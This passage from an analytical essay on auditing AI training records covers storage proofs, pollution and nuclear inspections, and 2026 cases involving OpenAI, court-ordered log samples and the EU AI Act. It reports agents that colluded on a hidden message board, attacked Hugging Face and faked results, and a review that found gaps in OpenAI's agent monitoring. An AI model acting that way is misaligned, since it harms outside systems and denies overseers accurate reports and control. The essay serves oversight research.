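The customer can do this check without either block, and can regenerate the secret numbers from a short key. If the company has lost block 8, it can't reliably give a matching answer, because it doesn't know the key. With realistic numbers, the chance of guessing correctly is negligible. The answer stays the same length even when the challenge covers hundreds of blocks.

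Ateniese and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of a file's blocks are missing, a challenge covering 300 blocks will detect the loss at least 95 per cent of the time, and one covering 460 will detect it at least 99 per cent of the time. The sample sizes are almost exactly the same for a long training log with 1 per cent bad records.

The customer in this scheme has a big advantage over a verifier of training, because the customer had the whole file and tagged it before handing it over, and so determined which data the checks would sample from. A verifier of training gets the log from the developer, so a similar test could show only that the developer still has every record it committed to. That would still be useful if an audit might take place years later. The verifier could test every few months that no records had disappeared, without seeing them, and leave replays for the audit itself.

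### Daily challenges on Filecoin

Filecoin is a network in which customers pay strangers to store files, so such tests must run without a trusted auditor. A storage provider commits to a specially encoded copy of the data, called a sealed sector, and records the commitment on a public blockchain. The network then issues challenges. According to Filecoin's *Proof-of-Spacetime (PoSt)*, the provider can answer them correctly only if it is storing the sealed copy.

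Filecoin uses two kinds of test. One applies to a provider that the network has just selected to add a block to the blockchain. The other applies to every provider and, according to Filecoin's documentation, checks whether the provider has kept the data continuously.

Small random tests are more likely to find a loss when they are repeated. Suppose a provider has lost 1 per cent of a sector, and each day's challenge tests ten random positions in it. One day's test has a 9.6 per cent chance of finding the loss, but 30 days of tests have a 95 per cent chance. Unlike an opened training record, a storage proof is short and doesn't require the provider to hand over the data.

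The random values come from drand. Filecoin's *Storage Power Consensus* requires each block to include every drand value issued since the previous epoch, so everyone uses the same values. If drand stops, programs that need a new value must wait for it rather than substitute another.

An early draft of the specification, *Proof of Spacetime*, required providers to report all damaged sectors before the network generated the challenge. The rule was meant to prevent a form of cheating that also matters for training records. Each report carried a penalty, so a provider that knew the challenge first could avoid most of the penalties by reporting only the damaged sectors in the sample. If 50 of its 1,000 sectors were damaged and the challenge covered 100, it would report about five, and the other 45 or so would go unnoticed.

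A protocol for training records could use the same deadline to treat accidental losses fairly. Before the random draw, the developer would list any lost or damaged records, up to an agreed maximum. It would fail if the draw then selected a lost or damaged record that was not on the list. If the maximum were 20, and no record could contain more than twice what it listed, a developer could hide at most 1.8 × 10^23 operations in those records, less than 2 per cent of the 10^25 it needs to hide.

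Filecoin is the best evidence that a public beacon can direct audits continuously among parties who don't trust each other. It is weaker evidence about honesty in general, because providers earn money for storage they can prove. They have every reason to list all of it and are tempted to claim more than they have, which random tests are good at exposing. A developer near a compute threshold is instead tempted to claim too little, and nothing in Filecoin's design addresses that.

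### Inspectors' judgement in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for selecting by judgement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether more inspections would reduce pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

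The experiment began in August 2009 with 960 plants, 480 in each group. Duflo and colleagues report in the article's supplement that the average plant had received about 1.2 inspections in the previous year. The officials who decided on penalties were not told which group an inspection report came from, so they couldn't go easier on one group. The final survey covered 82 per cent of the plants, and most of the others had closed.

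Duflo and colleagues found that an environmental regulator targeted its inspections aggressively. Half of the plants received fewer than one a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive ten. Extra inspections that the regulator did not target increased compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme violators than its targeted ones.

To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of random selection, they built a model of how the regulator and plants behave and fitted it to the experiment. They judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor, but in the model's simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator still reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

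The threefold figure depends on the model, because the experiment added random inspections to the regulator's usual ones and didn't compare a group that had only random inspections with one that had only targeted ones. Weak enforcement may also have limited what any extra inspection could achieve. The supplement's figures imply that even after a reading more than five times the legal limit, officials took no action against the plant about 70 per cent of the time. If only the worst violators face a real penalty, finding a moderate violator changes little, which gives a big advantage to a method that finds the worst ones.

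Still, the result casts doubt on choosing records only at random. A verifier may know from former employees, chip purchases or earlier audits that a particular month of training looks suspicious, and a uniform sample would waste that information.

The regulator and the verifier have different aims. The regulator wanted to reduce pollution as much as possible with a limited number of visits, and it didn't have to show that the plants it left out were clean. A verifier that replays 50 suspicious records and finds nothing wrong has learned a good deal about those 50, but may have learned little about the other 9,950. If it also opens a random sample, it can draw a conclusion about the rest.

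Judgement about what to check is probably most valuable when the verifier has information the developer can't edit. A factory owner can't easily rewrite the factory's history with its inspectors, but a developer can smooth out the warning signs in its own log, as in *ReplayAudit*'s experiments.

The random inspections in Gujarat also showed how good the regulator's judgement was. Without them, nobody could have known whether the plants it rarely visited were clean. A verifier can test its own judgement by comparing the failure rate of the records it found suspicious with that of the records it drew at random. If 5 of 50 suspicious records fail and none of 50 random ones do, its judgement seems to be working. If the rates are about the same after several audits, it should rely less on its judgement.

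A companion experiment in Gujarat studied how audits are affected by who chooses the auditor. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid the firm that audited its pollution. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, the experiment found that this arrangement encouraged corruption and false reports, while independent audits were more accurate and led factories to pollute less. A developer that can't choose which records are opened but can choose its verifier therefore keeps much of its advantage, particularly if the records are secret and nobody else can check the results.

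### Nuclear material that Iraq declared

In nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it has gone missing. At a storage site, the operator gives the inspectors a list of items. They count the items, choose some at random, and weigh or measure those.

The IAEA sets its sample sizes by starting with roughly how much material a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with one kilogram each. An operator who wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty at least eight of them, so inspectors who opened 62 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one.

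The operator could instead remove 4 per cent of the plutonium from every container, which also adds up to 8 kilograms. No container would be empty, and a rough measurement might not detect the difference. Inspectors therefore use quick tests on many items to find large losses, and precise measurements on a few to find small ones. A verifier of training records might need a similar mixture. Nuclear inspectors have the advantage that plutonium is a physical substance, which they can weigh and an operator can't copy.

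Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on the material it declared. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

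The earlier inspectors had done their assigned task. The entries on Iraq's list were accurate, but inspectors could have measured every gram on it without finding the programme, because the relevant uranium and equipment weren't listed.

Information from an Iraqi defector and intelligence from governments helped expose the programme. Inspectors also found evidence in June 1991, when they photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop the photography.

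Sampling the declared material still made it harder to divert. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it. Regular inspections would probably have exposed the diversion eventually, though perhaps not before Iraq could use the uranium.

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires states to declare much more, including uranium mines, research that doesn't use nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, including some that the state hasn't declared as nuclear sites. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium. The Protocol applies only to states that accept it, and even there, inspectors may miss hidden sites.

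For AI training, wider declarations might cover chip purchases, data centres, power contracts and all large computing jobs, including those the developer says were not training. An inspector could then look for chips or electricity use that the declared work doesn't explain. But a hidden training run leaves no physical residue like the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors can find. Once the developer has deleted the checkpoints and moved the model elsewhere, a later visit may find only chips running ordinary jobs, so the measurements have to take place during the run.

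## Who chose the records in AI investigations, lawsuits and rules

No international inspectorate checks AI training records the way the IAEA checks plutonium stores, but in 2026 OpenAI let several outside groups examine some of its internal records. Most of these records show how AI agents behaved, not how much computing a training run used. Selection poses much the same problem, though, because OpenAI held the records, wanted to keep most of them confidential and had its reputation at stake.

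In each case, what outsiders could learn depended on who decided which records were in scope, who picked from them, whether anyone had secured the records against changes beforehand, and who else could check the result.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

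OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model had gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store where the agents later built their message board. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators could compare the end date with the agents' logs and Hugging Face's own account, but the agreement didn't let them check the start date. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

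Important activity fell outside these dates. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. It had, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

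The omission of a wider pattern matters more because of a later lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court may not accept this allegation. If it is right, the investigators examined one of the 80 incidents, and OpenAI had already made that one public.

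### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators' main evidence was a set of transcripts, each of which recorded the actions and reasoning of one agent. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and take what OpenAI gave them. The set grew over three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
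| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A search for signs of intrusion | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same | Roughly 30% of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The earlier set, plus every match in a search for the message board's name | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of broader datasets that would settle the question. They also said they could continue with the existing datasets if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the existing ones, saying it would need much more time to reconstruct the rest.

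On the second visit, they measured the gap by taking 100 random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI searched more closely and found six.

Fifteen messages are too few to measure the share accurately, but they were enough to show that something was badly wrong. There would have been about a three in a million chance of finding six authors or fewer if the transcripts had covered 90 per cent of the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which around 300 were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of these and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

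OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and agreed to most of a new request for data. This time it selected the transcripts from the ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location, which gave 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. A simple rule like this is much easier to assess than a list of suspicious keywords, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like.

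The investigators repeated their test on the new set with another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, or probably did, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. This is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample supports it less firmly than "well over" implies. With one failure in 100, and if the six less certain matches are right, they could be 95 per cent confident that missing agents wrote less than about 4.7 per cent of the messages. The transcripts were less complete than the list of agents, because many transcripts had lost some activity. With seven exact actions missing out of 100, the same calculation allows for gaps of up to about 13 per cent.

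This is the best example so far of an outside group testing an AI company's records for omissions. As financial auditors do with shipping documents, the investigators started from one source and checked whether another contained the matching entries. They, not OpenAI, asked for the random draw, and OpenAI provided four times as many transcripts because of the result.

But the board was also OpenAI's record. The test couldn't detect agents that had attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board, and the investigators knew that some communication took place elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators thought this was plausible but didn't check it carefully.

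### Copies, readers and redactions

Nobody had published a hash of the transcripts or the board before the investigation. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran Artifactory, so they could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much. OpenAI assured them that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had. A hash of the copy, published on 20 July, would have let them confirm that nobody had changed it since.

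The investigators had only six days on the premises, too little time to read all the transcripts, most of which were very long, often millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though some of its copies had taken part in the attack. Agents had faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, and the first automated search for deception missed this.

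Sol also tended to accept the agents' own account of what they were doing. In The Indian Express, Hjalmar Wijk of METR called it "very credulous". An AI analyst's mistake left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. When checks are this unreliable, opening more records helps less than the sample-size formulas suggest. Still, the investigators point out that no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

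OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could say whether the redactions mattered, and they state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version has more than 100. The investigators, not OpenAI, chose the 30, but outsiders don't have the transcripts and can't check how typical the excerpts are.

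Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's cooperation and call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts and about $400,000 of computing credits, though METR took no payment. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth.

In a footnote, they also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This unusually candid admission shows that a company can influence a report without removing any text, because it can refuse to invite investigators next time.

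Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, objected to the idea that AI companies need special secrecy. She said that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can get access to AI systems too.

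OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report, and that it would use what it had learned to improve later investigations. It also published its own 38-page report, which covered the whole two months in less depth. The investigators' remit did not include checking that report.

Shlegeris's objection seems right. By the third visit, the evidence about one week in July was fairly complete, and the main findings about that week deserve a good deal of trust. But transcripts from that week, however many, could not show what the agents did to OpenAI's systems afterwards.

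### A review of the monitoring system

When the investigators arrived, one person from METR and one from Redwood were already testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour. That separate exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the testers had access to the company's code, monitoring settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

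One of the evaluators' main questions was what share of the agents' work the system monitored. They couldn't have worked this out from a log of monitored activity, but someone who can read the code can look for activity that never reaches the log. This gave the evaluators a better starting point than transcripts chosen by OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of the monitoring system.

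According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. This restriction is worse than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, because readers can't tell whether something important is missing. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

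OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. They had also examined the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

### Four outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have published their terms but not yet their findings, so for now only the terms can show who chooses the evidence.

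METR's assessment is the closest to the running example. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR will be able to sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and reports from the monitoring system. According to OpenAI's description, which Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

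Because METR chooses the records within the run, OpenAI has much less opportunity to show only good ones. But the agreement covers a single run, so even a perfect result would not be evidence about the others. A company could exploit such an arrangement by offering its best-behaved system. The largest run would be an odd choice for that purpose, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

Apollo will send six people for four months to assess four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer:

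- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is especially hard to support with a sample. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, by the rule of three there could still be as many as three attempts in every 10,000 sessions. Even that limit would hold only if the sessions were drawn at random from all internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Flagged behaviour is a useful place to look for problems, but it leaves out whatever the monitors missed.

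Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how requests for more evidence will work. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, along with many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

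Publishing refusals is weaker than NoCherry's rule, which counts a refused record as a failure. But it gives readers some of the same information, and a company that expects its refusals to be published may refuse less often. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire will study how models work internally to help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. This sounds useful, but more like technical help than an audit.

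Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessment teams.

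The restrictions on conversations may do more harm than the limits on data. An employee can mention a training run or log that isn't on any list, much as an Iraqi defector helped to expose a programme that Iraq hadn't declared. An assessor who meets only approved employees is less likely to hear about such omissions. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

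Zvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. He adds that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He is nevertheless glad that they are happening, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. (OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement.)

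*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale that would make such differences easier to see. The scale's four assurance levels range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception. OpenAI's pilots would presumably rank near the bottom, since they last weeks or months and depend heavily on material that OpenAI supplies.

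### Samples in copyright lawsuits

A company in a lawsuit can't simply decline to take part, and a judge can settle arguments over the sample. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

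Suppose OpenAI's search found 2,000 relevant conversations. If the news organisations received only those, they would have to trust the search, which might miss an article that ChatGPT had lightly reworded. With all 20 million conversations, they can run their own searches and estimate how common copying is. Judge Wang noted that conversations without any copying could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the legal exception for some unlicensed copying.

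Opening the records reduces the privacy of ChatGPT's users, most of whose conversations have nothing to do with newspapers. To protect them, the court relied on the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who may see the records.

If none of the 20 million conversations contained a copied article, then by the rule of three, up to 1,500 in every ten billion conversations could still contain one.

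The sample also depended on which conversations still existed. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order prevents later losses, and a company that ignores it risks punishment by the court. But the order can't restore conversations already deleted, and it doesn't make later changes to the logs detectable, as a published hash would.

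In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse the AI company Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how many records of its chatbot, Claude, were needed to find rare cases of copying. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen set the sample at five million pairs of prompts and answers. If one pair in a million contained copied lyrics, a random sample of that size would include five such pairs on average, and the chance of it including none would be less than 1 per cent. If one pair in ten million did, that chance would be about 61 per cent.

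### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act lets a regulator, the European Commission, choose the evidence. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documents that the law requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state what it wants and why. Under Article 92, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model if those documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

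These powers resemble risk-based selection. The Commission decides what to ask for, and neither article requires it to draw a random sample or the developer to commit to its records first. The developer still finds and hands over the records. It can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, which gives it a reason not to leave records out if the Commission has some way of discovering the omission.

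Article 91 seems broad enough for the Commission to ask a developer for a commitment first and then request the records that a public beacon selects. The developer might argue that the Commission doesn't need all of this to assess compliance, so it would be safest to agree on the procedure before a dispute begins.

| Case | Who decided what was in scope? | Who chose the records? | Did anyone fix the records first? | Who could recheck the result? |
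|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI, by keyword search; the investigators tested coverage with random messages | No | OpenAI |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI and the evaluators | The evaluators, within the code and documents they could see | No sign of it | OpenAI |
| METR's assessment of a training run | OpenAI and METR agreed on one run | METR, within the agreed access | Not in the published terms | Not yet clear |
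| Apollo's assessment | OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims | OpenAI supplies selected material, and Apollo runs its own tests | Not in the published terms | Not yet clear |
| Transluce's assessment | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, though Transluce will publish any refusals | Not in the published terms | OpenAI; a committee of its foundation's board gets the full findings |
| News organisations' suit against OpenAI | The two sides, then the court | OpenAI provided the 20 million, but the court didn't let it filter them | Partly: the court ordered it to keep its logs | Both sides' experts |
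| *Concord v. Anthropic* | The two sides, then the court | The court set the sample size, and Anthropic held the records | No sign of it | Both sides' experts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission | The Commission says what it wants, and the developer retrieves it | Not required | The Commission and its experts |
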